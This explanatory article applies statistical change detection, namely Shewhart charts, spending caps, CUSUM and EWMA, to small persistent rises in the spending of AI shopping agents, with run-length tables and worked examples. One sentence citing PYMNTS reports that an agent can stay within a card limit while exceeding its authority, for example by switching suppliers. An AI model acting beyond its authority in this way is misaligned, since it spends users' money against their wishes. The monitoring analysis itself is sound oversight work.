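# Statistical detection of small persistent shifts in transaction streams

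## Small persistent shifts and why single-transaction alarms miss them

A transaction stream is the series of payments one spender makes, in chronological order. The spender may be a person, a firm or software with access to a card. Each payment has a date, a seller and an amount, but most of the theory requires only the amount.

A small persistent shift in such a stream is a lasting change in the usual level of spending that is slight compared with the ordinary ups and downs. No single payment looks wrong, yet the extra money adds up. Engineers and statisticians have worked on detecting such shifts since the 1920s, at first for factories, where a machine that slowly goes out of adjustment poses the same problem. Consumer AI agents already make purchases. OpenAI's Dots can buy things through whatever accounts the user connects, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*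 (2026). More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts for Meta's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

Any stream scatters. An agent that shops for a household may place one order for $9 and the next for $130 without anything having gone wrong. The baseline is the distribution of transactions while spending is as intended, and two numbers summarise it: the mean, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely single transactions scatter around the mean. Normal variation is the scatter that the baseline already contains. ("Normal" means ordinary here. The normal distribution, the bell curve of the textbooks, is a separate idea and comes in further down.)

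Suppose that an agent's purchases average $40 with a standard deviation of $60. These figures are illustrative; nobody measured them. A standard deviation larger than the mean may look odd, but many small orders and an occasional large one will produce it. Now the mean rises by 15%, to $46, perhaps because the agent has started to pick slightly dearer brands or to pay for faster delivery. Whether $6 is a lot depends on the scatter around it, so statisticians divide the change in the mean by the baseline standard deviation of one transaction. The result is the standardised shift, δ:

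δ = (new mean − baseline mean) / standard deviation = (46 − 40) / 60 = 0.1

JMP's *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts*, part of the manual for a statistics program, gives the same definition. If the agent bought only printer paper, at prices with a standard deviation of $3, the same $6 rise would be a shift of δ = 2, and anyone who checked the orders would see it within a week or two. At δ = 0.1, the rise is a tenth of a standard deviation.

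The mean can shift in a step or a ramp. In a step, it jumps at once and stays at the new level. For example, it is $40 up to purchase 500 and $46 from purchase 501 on. In a ramp, it changes gradually. If it rises by two cents with each purchase, it takes 300 purchases to climb the same $6. Ramps are harder to detect because the mean has barely moved at first. *Statistical Process Control* (Knoth, 2024), a package for the programming language R, treats drift in the mean as a separate case when computing how long an alarm takes. The numbers below are for steps.

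Unlike a persistent shift, an outlier is a single transaction far from the baseline, after which spending returns to its previous level. A $400 purchase by the agent is six standard deviations above the mean, so almost any alarm would detect it. It costs $360 more than the average purchase. The $6 shift adds the same amount over 60 purchases, and the extra spending keeps growing after that.

### Shewhart's control chart

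The standard tool for outliers is the control chart, which Walter Shewhart proposed at Bell Labs in May 1924. The telephone company had to bury amplifiers and other equipment, which made failures expensive to repair, so its engineers wanted steadier manufacturing. They had also noticed that readjusting a process after every bad item made the output more variable. They needed to separate the variation that a process always has from the variation that has a particular cause, so that they would investigate only the second kind.

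Shewhart plotted the measurements in order and drew a centre line at the baseline mean, with control limits three standard deviations above and below it. A point outside the limits is a signal to investigate. For the agent, the centre line is at $40 and the upper limit is at 40 + 3 × 60 = $220. The lower limit is at −$140, which no purchase can reach. This is a threshold alarm, a rule that tests one transaction, or one period, at a time against a fixed limit.

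If the measurements follow a normal distribution, a point has a 0.0027 probability of falling outside the three-standard-deviation limits by chance. According to NIST's *What are Control Charts?*, a page in the US standards agency's handbook of engineering statistics, a probability of about this size is customary but arbitrary, and the choice depends on how much risk of investigating a false alarm managers will accept.

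A good alarm has a long false-alarm interval and a short detection delay. The false-alarm interval, known in the literature as the in-control average run length (ARL0), is the average number of transactions until an alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the number of transactions between the start of a shift and the alarm.

For Shewhart's chart both follow from one probability. Let p be the chance that a single point falls outside the limits, and suppose that the points are independent of one another. Call the average wait for an alarm m. After one point, either the alarm has come or, with probability 1 − p, the wait begins afresh. So m = 1 + (1 − p)m, which gives m = 1/p. With no change, p is 0.0027 and the false-alarm interval is 1/0.0027, or about 370 points. After a shift of δ, the upper limit is only 3 − δ standard deviations from the new mean and the lower limit is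 3 + δ away, so that

p = Φ(−3 + δ) + Φ(−3 − δ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Putting in values for δ gives the following delays, with the rise in the agent's average purchase alongside.

| Shift δ | Rise in the mean | Chance that one point falls outside the limits | Average number of points to an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none | 0.27% | 370 |
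| 0.1 | $6 | 0.28% | 353 |
| 0.25 | $15 | 0.36% | 281 |
| 0.5 | $30 | 0.64% | 155 |
| 1 | $60 | 2.3% | 44 |
| 2 | $120 | 16% | 6.3 |
| 3 | $180 | 50% | 2 |

The chart works well for the large shifts at the bottom of the table. If the agent's average purchase jumped by $180, an alarm would follow after about two purchases. At δ = 1, the average purchase rises by $60, which more than doubles it, but the wait is 44 purchases. At δ = 0.1, the wait is 353 purchases, compared with 370 when the average hasn't changed.

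Those last two numbers are so close that an alarm is almost no evidence of a shift this size. An alarm is only 5% more likely at any given purchase with the shift than without it, so about nineteen in twenty alarms after the shift would have come anyway. The waits follow a geometric distribution, and *Average Run Length (ARL)*, from the statistics add-in maker SigmaXL, notes that the standard deviation of such a wait is about as large as its mean. Over 100 purchases, the chance of at least one alarm is 24% if spending is unchanged and 25% if it has gone up by 15%. By the time the average alarm arrives, the agent has overspent by 353 × $6, or roughly $2,100.

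The chart detects small rises poorly partly because it has two limits. A rise makes purchases more likely to cross the upper limit but less likely to cross the lower one, and the two effects nearly cancel. Since no purchase can fall below −$140, arguably only the upper limit should count for spending. With that limit alone, the normal distribution gives a false alarm every 741 purchases on average and an average delay of 536 purchases at δ = 0.1. The proportional gap between these two figures is larger than with both limits, but the delay is also longer.

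The normal distribution also describes purchase amounts poorly. With a mean of $40 and a standard deviation of $60, it would put a quarter of them below zero. Real amounts are skewed, with a long tail of large purchases, and NIST warns that such skew makes false alarms above the upper limit more frequent. In its example, a count of events that averages 0.8 has a 0.009 chance of exceeding the three-standard-deviation limit, about nine times the usual figure. The normal distribution is still useful as a simple case because it shows how little a threshold alarm achieves at δ = 0.1 even without skew.

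### Spending caps

Many people set caps on their spending, and a cap on single purchases is a threshold alarm with the limit chosen by hand. Walmart's Agent Profiles, introduced in *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026), are a recent example of spending caps. Customers can either approve every purchase an agent makes or let it buy within a limit, and Walmart gives $50, $100 or $200 as examples. Rijo (2026), in *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits*, notes that Walmart does not say whether the limit applies per order, per day or per month.

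Suppose the cap is $200 per order. Under the normal model, the illustrative agent hits the cap about once in 261 purchases before the shift and once in 195 after it. A customer who sees one refused order every few months could not tell these rates apart. These figures also assume that the whole distribution moves up together. If the agent's $25 orders become $31 orders while its large orders stay the same, the shift does not change how often it hits the cap. A $50 cap would do no better, because it would refuse more than two in five purchases even when spending was as intended.

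A person who approves every purchase has the same difficulty, because each $46 basket looks fine on its own. Systems that ask only when the stakes are high have a similar problem. Muse pays with the user's card, and *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) describes a separate system, Sentinel, that allows low-risk tasks and asks before anything consequential. If a purchase counts as consequential because of its size, a $6 rise will not prompt a question.

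Companies have long concentrated their checks on large payments too. In one survey covered by *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026), from the payments news outlet PYMNTS, 61% of firms reserved real-time identity verification signals for high-value or high-risk payments. The article also notes that an agent can stay within a card's limit and still exceed its authority, for instance by switching from the approved supplier to a cheaper one. A statistical alarm for increased spending would not catch that switch either. Caps are still useful because they limit the damage from any one purchase.

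A small shift is easier to detect in a monthly budget, because a month's total adds many purchases together. Suppose the agent makes 100 independent purchases a month. The total then averages $4,000, with a standard deviation of $600 (60 × √100), because independent scatter grows only with the square root of the number of purchases. A shift in the mean grows with the number itself, so the extra $6 per purchase adds $600 a month. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations in one purchase is therefore a shift of 1 standard deviation in the monthly total.

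How much this helps depends on how far the budget is above the usual total. With a budget of $5,800, three standard deviations above the usual total, the shifted spending goes over about once in 44 months. With a budget of $5,000, it goes over about once in 4 months, compared with once in 21 months before the shift, which begins to be informative. But the running total restarts each month, so five months in a row at $4,600 all pass, even though together they would be good evidence that something had changed.

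### Lowering the limit

A limit that is too high to catch small shifts can be lowered. The effect can be calculated with the same formula, using other multiples of the standard deviation in place of 3.

| Control limits | Upper limit for the agent | False-alarm interval | Average delay at δ = 0.1 | Average delay at δ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 standard deviations | $250 | 2,149 | 2,016 | 161 |
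| 3 | $220 | 370 | 353 | 44 |
| 2.5 | $190 | 81 | 78 | 15 |
| 2 | $160 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

Lowering the limit to two standard deviations cuts the delay for the $6 shift from 353 purchases to 21, but it also produces a false alarm about every 22 purchases. For an agent with 100 purchases a month, that means four or five false alarms each month. Whoever checks them learns almost nothing about the shift, because a shifted stream produces alarms at nearly the same rate. In every row of the table, the delay at δ = 0.1 is between 94% and 98% of the false-alarm interval. Moving the limit therefore changes how often alarms occur but hardly changes the proportion caused by the shift.

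The trade is more favourable at δ = 1, where it might be reasonable to accept a false alarm every 81 purchases to cut the delay from 44 purchases to 15. Factories mostly have not made this trade. According to teaching notes from Auburn University, false alarms are expensive and disrupt production, so designers of Shewhart charts keep them to about 27 in 10,000 samples.

Engineers partly solved this problem quite early by adding rules about patterns. NIST gives the example of 30 points within the limits, with the first 25 above the centre line and the last 5 below it. The sequence is clearly unusual even though no single point is. SigmaXL's *Shewhart ARL* reports simulation results for a chart that uses eight such tests, including the three-standard-deviation limit. The average delay at δ = 1 falls from 43.9 points to 9.7, but the interval between false alarms also falls, from 370 points to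 88.5.

Adding the extra rules is a somewhat better trade-off than tightening the limits. A plain chart with limits tight enough to give a false alarm every 88.5 points (about 2.53 standard deviations) takes about 16 points to signal at δ = 1, while the chart with the extra rules takes fewer than 10. Both charts give false alarms equally often, so the gain must come from using several points together.

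Pattern rules do this crudely, because they use only the chart zone each point falls in and cover only a short run of points. Later methods accumulate evidence from every transaction. CUSUM, for example, keeps a running sum of deviations from the baseline. ASTM Standardization News (2016), the magazine of an international standards body, offers a rule of thumb for when to use these methods. If the smallest shift that matters is at least 1.5 standard deviations, Shewhart's chart is sufficient by itself. For smaller shifts, such as the agent's $6, which is a fifteenth of that threshold, it recommends keeping the chart and running a CUSUM or a weighted moving average beside it.

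## How CUSUM accumulates evidence

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, grew out of the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. That test addresses a simpler problem. It decides between two fixed hypotheses and stops as soon as the data are clear enough.

### Wald's test

For the illustrative shopping agent, one hypothesis is that purchases average $40 and the other is that they average $46, with a standard deviation of $60 in both cases. Each purchase has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability density of its amount under the second hypothesis divided by the density under the first. The ratios of independent purchases multiply, so their logarithms add. If the amounts follow a normal distribution and z is an amount in standardised form (its distance from the baseline mean in standard deviations), the log-likelihood ratio of one purchase is

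ℓ = δz − δ²/2 = δ(z − δ/2)

A $100 purchase has z = 1, so with δ = 0.1 it contributes 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. A purchase of that size is only about 10% more likely with the shift than without it. A $40 purchase contributes −0.005. The average contribution is also −0.005 while spending is as intended, and it rises to +0.005 after the shift.

Wald's test adds up the contributions until the total reaches an upper limit, where it accepts the shift, or a lower limit, where it accepts the baseline. For a 1% chance of each kind of error, Wald's approximation puts the limits at about +4.6 and −4.6. If the shift is real, the test needs about 900 purchases on average, compared with about 2,200 for a test with a fixed sample size and the same error rates. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error probabilities has a smaller average sample size under either hypothesis (Bartroff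 and Tartakovsky, 2024, *Beyond boundaries*). The proof requires independent observations that all come from the same distribution.

This test assumes the stream is either shifted throughout or not at all, but real shifts start partway through. Suppose the agent spends as intended for 500 purchases and then shifts. By then, the test may well have accepted the baseline and stopped. If the test has no lower limit, its total is about −2.5 when the shift begins and takes another 500 purchases to climb back to zero.

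### Page's restart

E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, solved this in 1954 by restarting the test every time it accepts the baseline. He also raised the lower limit to zero, so the test restarts as soon as the evidence for a shift is gone. According to Basseville and Nikiforov's textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* (1993), Page chose zero by intuition, and later authors proved the choice right.

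The same procedure comes out of a different line of reasoning. If a shift began at purchase j, the evidence for it by purchase n is the sum of the log-likelihood ratios from j to n. Nobody knows j, so take the starting point that makes the sum largest, and count the evidence as zero if every sum is negative:

G(n) = max(0, largest value over j of ℓ(j) + … + ℓ(n))

This looks as if it requires checking every starting point again after each purchase. It doesn't. A new purchase adds the same ℓ(n) to the sums of all the earlier starting points, so the one that led before still leads among them. The only new candidate is a shift that begins with purchase n itself. The whole calculation therefore reduces to

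G(n) = max(0, G(n − 1) + ℓ(n))

and a computer needs to store just one number per stream.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, described CUSUM as a series of parallel one-sided Wald tests, with a new one starting at every purchase. None has a lower limit, and the alarm comes when any test reaches the upper limit. If nothing has changed, a single test has at most an e⁻⁵ chance, or 0.7%, of ever reaching a limit of 5, but because a new test starts at every purchase, one will eventually reach it. CUSUM therefore has a false-alarm interval rather than a single error probability.

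### The formula for normal data

For normal data, dividing everything by δ gives the usual form of CUSUM:

S = max(0, S + z − k), with k = δ/2 and an alarm when S > h

Here k is the allowance and h is the decision limit. The allowance puts the dividing line halfway between the old mean and the new one. For the agent, that line is $43, so purchases above $43 raise the sum and purchases below it lower the sum.

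Without the allowance, S would be a running total of deviations. While nothing changed, its average would stay at zero, but its standard deviation would grow with the square root of the number of purchases, reaching 20 after 400 purchases. Sooner or later, S would cross any fixed limit. The allowance counters this by lowering the total at each purchase. Without the reset, however, S would tend to fall further below zero the longer the agent behaved well, and a later shift would take longer to detect because S would have to climb back up first. Bourazas (2026), in the lecture course *Statistical Process Control*, justifies the reset by pointing out that a negative sum means only that recent data look ordinary.

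Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, plotted a simulated stream with the same shift as the agent's, a rise of 0.1 standard deviations, starting at observation 500. The rise is invisible in a plot of the raw data. CUSUM signalled 60 observations after the change with a limit of 2 on the log-likelihood scale (h = 20), but gave a false alarm at observation 112 when the limit was 1. The 60-observation delay was, by luck, shorter than average. David Siegmund's approximate formula gives an average delay of about 250 observations at the higher limit when the sum starts from zero, and a false-alarm interval of about 1,000.

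The derivation also works for known distributions other than the normal, but the log-likelihood ratio takes a different form. Suppose the agent's purchases stay the same size but become more frequent, rising from an average of three a day to four. If the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for such counts, Bourazas's formula gives an allowance of (4 − 3)/(ln 4 − ln 3), or about 3.48 purchases a day.

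Shewhart's chart is also a special case of CUSUM. If h is zero, the sum passes the limit whenever a single z exceeds k, so a Shewhart chart with an upper limit of three standard deviations is a CUSUM with k = 3 and h = 0. By the rule k = δ/2, that chart is best suited to a shift of δ = 6, which would raise the agent's average purchase from $40 to $400.

### A worked example

Detecting a shift of 0.1 takes too many purchases to work through by hand, so this example uses a larger shift and invented amounts. Suppose the agent also places a weekly grocery order that averages $120 with a standard deviation of $20. Starting with order 6, the underlying average rises to $140, so δ = 1 and k = 0.5.

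| Order | Amount | z | z − 0.5 | Running sum without reset | CUSUM (S) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $126 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | $102 | −0.9 | −1.4 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 3 | $142 | 1.1 | 0.6 | −1.0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | $112 | −0.4 | −0.9 | −1.9 | 0 |
| 5 | $124 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −2.2 | 0 |
| 6 | $148 | 1.4 | 0.9 | −1.3 | 0.9 |
| 7 | $132 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −1.2 | 1.0 |
| 8 | $158 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
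| 9 | $118 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.4 | 1.8 |
| 10 | $144 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| 11 | $138 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| 12 | $162 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| 13 | $126 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 14 | $150 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 5.3 |

A threshold alarm set at three standard deviations signals only for an order above $180, and the largest order here is $162, so it never signals. CUSUM signals at order 12 if h = 4 and at order 14 if h = 5. By order 12, the household has placed seven orders at the higher level, at an expected extra cost of $140.

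Order 3 raised the sum to 0.6, and order 4 brought it back to zero. Order 9 was slightly below the old average and lowered the sum by 0.6, but earlier orders had raised it enough to keep it above zero. In the column without the reset, the sum is already 2.2 below zero when the shift begins, after only five ordinary weeks, and it reaches neither limit by order 14.

The table can also be used to estimate when the shift began. S was last zero at order 5, so the best-fitting change point is order 6, because S is the evidence for the most favourable starting point. The estimate is exactly right here because the numbers are tidy, but in a real stream it can easily be several purchases off.

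### Decreases and head starts

The CUSUM above responds only to increases. For decreases, a second sum uses the deviations with the opposite sign:

S⁻ = max(0, S⁻ − z − k)

A two-sided CUSUM signals when either sum passes h. Someone worried about overspending may need only the upper sum, but a drop in spending can also matter, for example if an agent starts to skip orders or buy inferior goods. Using both sums roughly doubles the rate of false alarms at the same h.

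In 1982 James Lucas and Ronald Crosier proposed a head start, in which S begins above zero, commonly at h/2. The alarm then comes sooner if the stream has already shifted when monitoring begins. Otherwise, the sum usually drifts back to zero and the head start soon stops mattering. Their run-length calculations, as summarised in the JMP manual, support both points. For a one-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5, Siegmund's approximation gives a delay at δ = 1 of about 6 transactions with the head start and about 10 without it. The head start shortens the false-alarm interval by only about 4%.

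A head start is useful when a shift is most likely to be present already, such as at the first purchase after a software update or at the restart after an alarm, when the investigator may not have fixed the cause. iTeh's *Control charts*, which describes the international standard on CUSUM charts, lists the head start among the standard's decision schemes.

### Published run lengths

The manual for the statistics program SAS contains run-length tables for many settings. The figures below are for k = 0.5 and sums that start at zero. The last column repeats the delays of Shewhart's chart.

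| Shift δ | One-sided, h = 4 | One-sided, h = 5 | Two-sided, h = 5 | Shewhart, 3 standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 335.37 | 930.89 | 465.44 | 370 |
| 0.25 | 77.08 | 141.69 | 139.49 | 281 |
| 0.5 | 26.68 | 38.01 | 38.00 | 155 |
| 1 | 8.38 | 10.38 | 10.38 | 44 |
| 2 | 3.34 | 4.01 | 4.01 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 2.19 | 2.57 | 2.57 | 2 |

Raising h from 4 to 5 nearly triples the one-sided false-alarm interval, from 335 transactions to 931, but adds only two transactions to the delay at δ = 1. Raising the limit on a Shewhart chart gives a less favorable trade-off. Before the shift, the cumulative sum can reach a higher limit only through an unusual run of large values, which becomes much rarer with each extra unit of h. After the shift, the sum climbs by about half a unit per transaction, so it takes about two more transactions to climb an extra unit.

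At δ = 1, the two-sided CUSUM with h = 5 is about four times as fast as Shewhart's chart, even though it gives fewer false alarms. SAS's *Cusum Charts Compared with Shewhart Charts* gives the same factor, quoting a 1976 paper by Lucas. Shewhart's chart is faster for large shifts. At δ = 3, it needs 2 transactions and CUSUM needs 2.57, because CUSUM raises an immediate alarm only if a single value lifts the sum past h. Running both charts, as ASTM's magazine recommends, covers small and large shifts.

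### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

In these figures, CUSUM beats one rival. To compare it with every possible rule, Lorden needed a single measure of delay, because a rule's delay depends on when the shift comes and on the purchases just before it. Lorden's worst-case delay is the average delay for the least favourable change point and past. For CUSUM, the least favourable past is one that leaves S at zero when the shift begins. The delays in the table were calculated with S starting at zero, so they are worst-case delays in Lorden's sense.

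Lorden proved that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal. As the required false-alarm interval grows without limit, the ratio of CUSUM's worst-case delay to the shortest possible delay approaches 1. The proof also gives a lower bound on the delay of any rule, which helps in calculating sample sizes. Because the result is asymptotic, it does not rule out a better rule at a particular interval, such as 500 transactions.

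In *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, Moustakides (1986) proved that, for any required false-alarm interval, no rule that meets it has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. Xie and colleagues note that the exact theorem covers a slight variant of CUSUM, which applies the reset just before adding each observation rather than just after. With a positive limit, both versions signal at the same moments. Ya'acov Ritov gave a different proof in 1990, and Moustakides states in *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) that these results apply to independent, identically distributed observations.

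Moustakides's theorem concerns the worst-case delay, but people, including Bourazas, sometimes shorten it to the claim that CUSUM has the shortest average delay of any chart with the same false-alarm interval. A CUSUM with a head start is a counterexample to the shortened claim. Its delay is much shorter for a shift at the first transaction, and a tiny increase in h restores its false-alarm interval. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because the head start helps only at the beginning.

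It is debatable whether the worst case is the right target. Xie and colleagues call Lorden's measure pessimistic because it assumes the past observations that most delay detection. In 1985, Moshe Pollak proposed a less strict measure, which averages over the pasts that haven't yet caused an alarm. CUSUM is asymptotically optimal for that measure too, but so is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting points of the shift, whereas CUSUM takes the largest. Shewhart's chart is optimal for maximising the chance of an alarm on the very first shifted observation, but that matters little for a slow leak of money.

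### Dependent purchases and a wrong baseline

The optimality theorems assume independent observations, but spending often violates this assumption. An agent that stocks up for a party makes several large purchases in a row, and CUSUM treats each as independent evidence of a shift. Bourazas gives the effect for a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 3.502, which has a false-alarm interval of 200 observations when they are independent. If each deviation from the mean carries over half of the previous one, the interval drops to 38. If it carries over half with the sign reversed, so that high values tend to precede low ones, the interval rises to 743.

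The usual remedy for dependent data is to fit a model that predicts each value from the earlier ones and run CUSUM on the prediction errors. This works only as well as the model predicts. Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025) explain in *Change, dependence, and discovery* that the classical proof for Wald's test fails for dependent data because the steps of the log-likelihood ratio are no longer independent and identically distributed. In 1998 Tze Leung Lai extended the theory of change detection to dependent data, but his result is only asymptotic.

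CUSUM also assumes a known baseline, but in practice the baseline has to be estimated. An average over 100 purchases has a standard error of 0.1 standard deviations, which is as large as the agent's entire shift. For a one-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5, Siegmund's formula gives a false-alarm interval of about 415 transactions if the estimated mean is one standard error too low, compared with 931 in the table. If the estimate is one standard error too high, the interval is about 2,260, but real shifts take longer to detect. For a CUSUM tuned to δ = 0.1, the low estimate makes ordinary spending look exactly like the shift, so false alarms come as quickly as genuine ones.

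The baseline includes the standard deviation as well as the mean. According to Bourazas, if the standard deviation doubles while the mean stays the same, the CUSUM with a false-alarm interval of 200 observations will signal after about 15. An alarm is therefore evidence that the distribution has changed, but not always that average spending has gone up.

Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, call the assumption of a single known distribution before and after the change "extremely oversimplified". One response is to design for the hardest case in a range. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) sets out conditions under which a CUSUM for the two least distinguishable distributions is optimal against the whole range. If the agent's usual average is between $38 and $42, and a shift means an average of at least $46, the cautious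 design is a CUSUM for a rise from $42 to $46. Its dividing line is $44 instead of $43. The higher line gives more protection against false alarms but lengthens the detection delay when the true baseline is $40.

### Tuning for the wrong shift

Nobody knows the size of a future shift in advance, which makes it the hardest premise to meet. The fair way to measure how much a wrong guess delays detection is to compare charts with equal false-alarm intervals. Bourazas lists the decision limits that give a one-sided CUSUM an interval of 500: 7.267 for k = 0.25, 4.389 for k = 0.5 and 2.323 for k = 1. Interpolating in the SAS tables at these limits gives roughly the following delays.

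| Shift the chart is tuned for | Delay if δ = 0.5 | Delay if δ = 1 | Delay if δ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 26 | 10.4 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 31 | 9.2 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 56 | 12.2 | 3.1 |

A chart tuned for δ = 1 takes 31 transactions to detect a shift of δ = 0.5, compared with 26 for a chart tuned for that shift. It takes 3.6 transactions to detect a shift of δ = 2, compared with 3.1. Misjudging the shift by a factor of two in either direction therefore adds less than a fifth to the best delay in these cases. Overestimating the shift by a factor of four is more serious. A chart tuned for δ = 2 takes 56 transactions to detect a shift of δ = 0.5, more than twice the best delay.

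Overestimating the shift is worse than underestimating it because of the allowance, k. If the true shift is half the size the CUSUM is tuned for, the average deviation equals k, so the sum has no upward trend and reaches h only through random variation. If the shift is smaller still, the sum tends downward even after the change. The common default of k = 0.5 is therefore a poor choice for the agent. By Siegmund's formula, a CUSUM with this default and a false-alarm interval of 500 detects the $6 rise after about 250 purchases on average, while one with k = 0.05 and the same interval takes about 166.

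Basseville and Nikiforov list three ways to choose the shift in advance: the smallest that matters, the most likely, or the one that would do the most harm if it went undetected. For spending, the smallest shift that matters is usually the safest choice, since larger shifts still raise the alarm fairly quickly. It also lets the account holder set k in dollars. If a rise of less than $6 per purchase isn't worth investigating, k is half of that, or $3.

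## EWMA and how it compares with CUSUM

The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, is the other standard chart for small shifts. S. W. Roberts introduced it in 1959. CUSUM adds up deviations until the sum crosses a limit, whereas EWMA keeps a running average in which old purchases gradually lose their influence. After each purchase x, the new average E is a mixture of that purchase and the old average:

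E = λx + (1 − λ)E

The smoothing weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and E usually starts at the baseline mean. With λ = 1, the chart uses only the latest purchase and is the same as Shewhart's chart. With a smaller λ, a purchase made j transactions ago has a weight of λ(1 − λ)^j in the current average.

| Smoothing weight λ | Latest purchase | 10 purchases ago | 50 purchases ago | 200 purchases ago |
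| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 20% | 2.1% | 0.0003% | practically zero |
| 0.05 | 5% | 3.0% | 0.38% | 0.0002% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.90% | 0.61% | 0.13% |

According to JMP's *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts*, λ is typically about 0.2. At that value, about half of the total weight falls on the last three purchases. With λ = 0.01, half falls on the last 69 purchases.

Averaging reduces the scatter. If purchases are independent with standard deviation σ, then after i purchases E has a standard deviation of

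σ × √( λ/(2 − λ) × [1 − (1 − λ)^(2i)] )

and the chart signals when E is more than L of these standard deviations from the baseline mean. The term in square brackets is small at first, because E starts exactly at the baseline and has had little time to wander, and it approaches 1 as purchases accumulate. The exact limits therefore start narrow and widen.

The example below applies an EWMA with λ = 0.1 and L = 2.814 to six invented purchases by the illustrative shopping agent, which has a mean of $40 and a standard deviation of $60.

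| Purchase | Amount | E | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $25 | $38.50 | $56.90 |
| 2 | $90 | $43.70 | $62.70 |
| 3 | $15 | $40.80 | $66.50 |
| 4 | $130 | $49.70 | $69.20 |
| 5 | $30 | $47.70 | $71.30 |
| 6 | $70 | $50.00 | $72.80 |

The upper limit eventually settles at $78.70. Many charts use this final value from the start, which is simpler but makes them slow to detect a shift that is already present when monitoring begins. EWMA is easier to interpret than CUSUM because E is in dollars and a householder can read it as the agent's recent average purchase.

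### Choosing the smoothing weight

After the agent's $6 shift, the expected value of E climbs from $40 towards $46. With λ = 0.1, E has a long-run standard deviation of $13.80, so the shift is less than half a standard deviation. With λ = 0.01, the standard deviation is only $4.25 and the same shift is 1.4 standard deviations, but the expected value takes 69 purchases to climb half of the $6.

Roberts had to estimate run lengths by simulation. Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, calculated them by dividing the range between the limits into narrow bands and working out the probability that E moves from each band to every other. They set L separately for each λ so that every chart had a false-alarm interval of 500. These are some of their average delays, for two-sided charts that start at the baseline:

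| Shift δ | λ = 1 (Shewhart) | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.03 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 374 | 255 | 150 | 106 | 84.1 | 76.7 |
| 0.5 | 201 | 88.8 | 41.8 | 31.3 | 28.8 | 29.3 |
| 1 | 54.6 | 17.5 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 11.4 | 12.6 |
| 2 | 7.26 | 3.63 | 3.74 | 4.36 | 5.23 | 5.99 |
| 3 | 2.15 | 1.93 | 2.38 | 2.87 | 3.50 | 4.03 |

The best λ is smaller for smaller shifts. At this false-alarm interval, it is about 0.36 for δ = 2, between 0.12 and 0.15 for δ = 1, and 0.05 for δ = 0.5. It also falls as false alarms become rarer. For δ = 0.5 and an interval of 5,000, it is 0.03. Textbooks of the time often suggested values between 0.25 and 0.5, which Lucas and Saccucci found suitable only for shifts of about two standard deviations. They also disagreed with J. Stuart Hunter's proposal to choose the λ that best forecasts the next observation from past data. They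 argued that past data are a guide, but the chart has to guard against shifts that haven't happened yet.

Their table stops at δ = 0.25, but a continuous-time approximation that matches their delay of 76.7 to within 1% extends it to the agent's shift of 0.1. With the false-alarm interval still at 500, the delay is about 245 purchases for λ = 0.03, about 215 for λ = 0.01, and roughly 370 for the customary λ = 0.2. An EWMA with default settings therefore takes much longer than necessary to detect a 15% rise in spending.

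### The two charts side by side

On simulated data, EWMA and CUSUM charts often signal at the same point. In JMP's example, the mean rises by one standard deviation at point 36, and both charts signal at point 43.

Lucas and Saccucci compared the two-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 to an EWMA with the same false-alarm interval (λ = 0.133, L = 2.856). They calculated the delay for charts that start at the baseline, for charts that have already run for a long time without a shift, and for an EWMA in its worst possible position when the shift comes.

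| Shift δ | EWMA, at start | CUSUM, at start | EWMA, after a quiet period | CUSUM, after a quiet period | EWMA, worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 465 | 465 | 459 | 459 | 310 |
| 0.25 | 116 | 139 | 114 | 137 | 97.6 |
| 0.5 | 33.3 | 38.0 | 32.6 | 36.4 | 34.2 |
| 1 | 10.1 | 10.4 | 9.84 | 9.62 | 13.3 |
| 2 | 4.04 | 4.01 | 3.98 | 3.68 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 2.62 | 2.57 | 2.61 | 2.38 | 4.21 |

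Both charts are designed for δ = 1. EWMA detects smaller shifts faster, by 17% at δ = 0.25, while CUSUM is slightly faster for larger ones. Lucas and Saccucci saw little practical difference and suggested that an organisation keep using whichever chart it already has. In 2014 Douglas Hawkins and Qifan Wu compared the two and also concluded that which is faster depends on the size of the shift.

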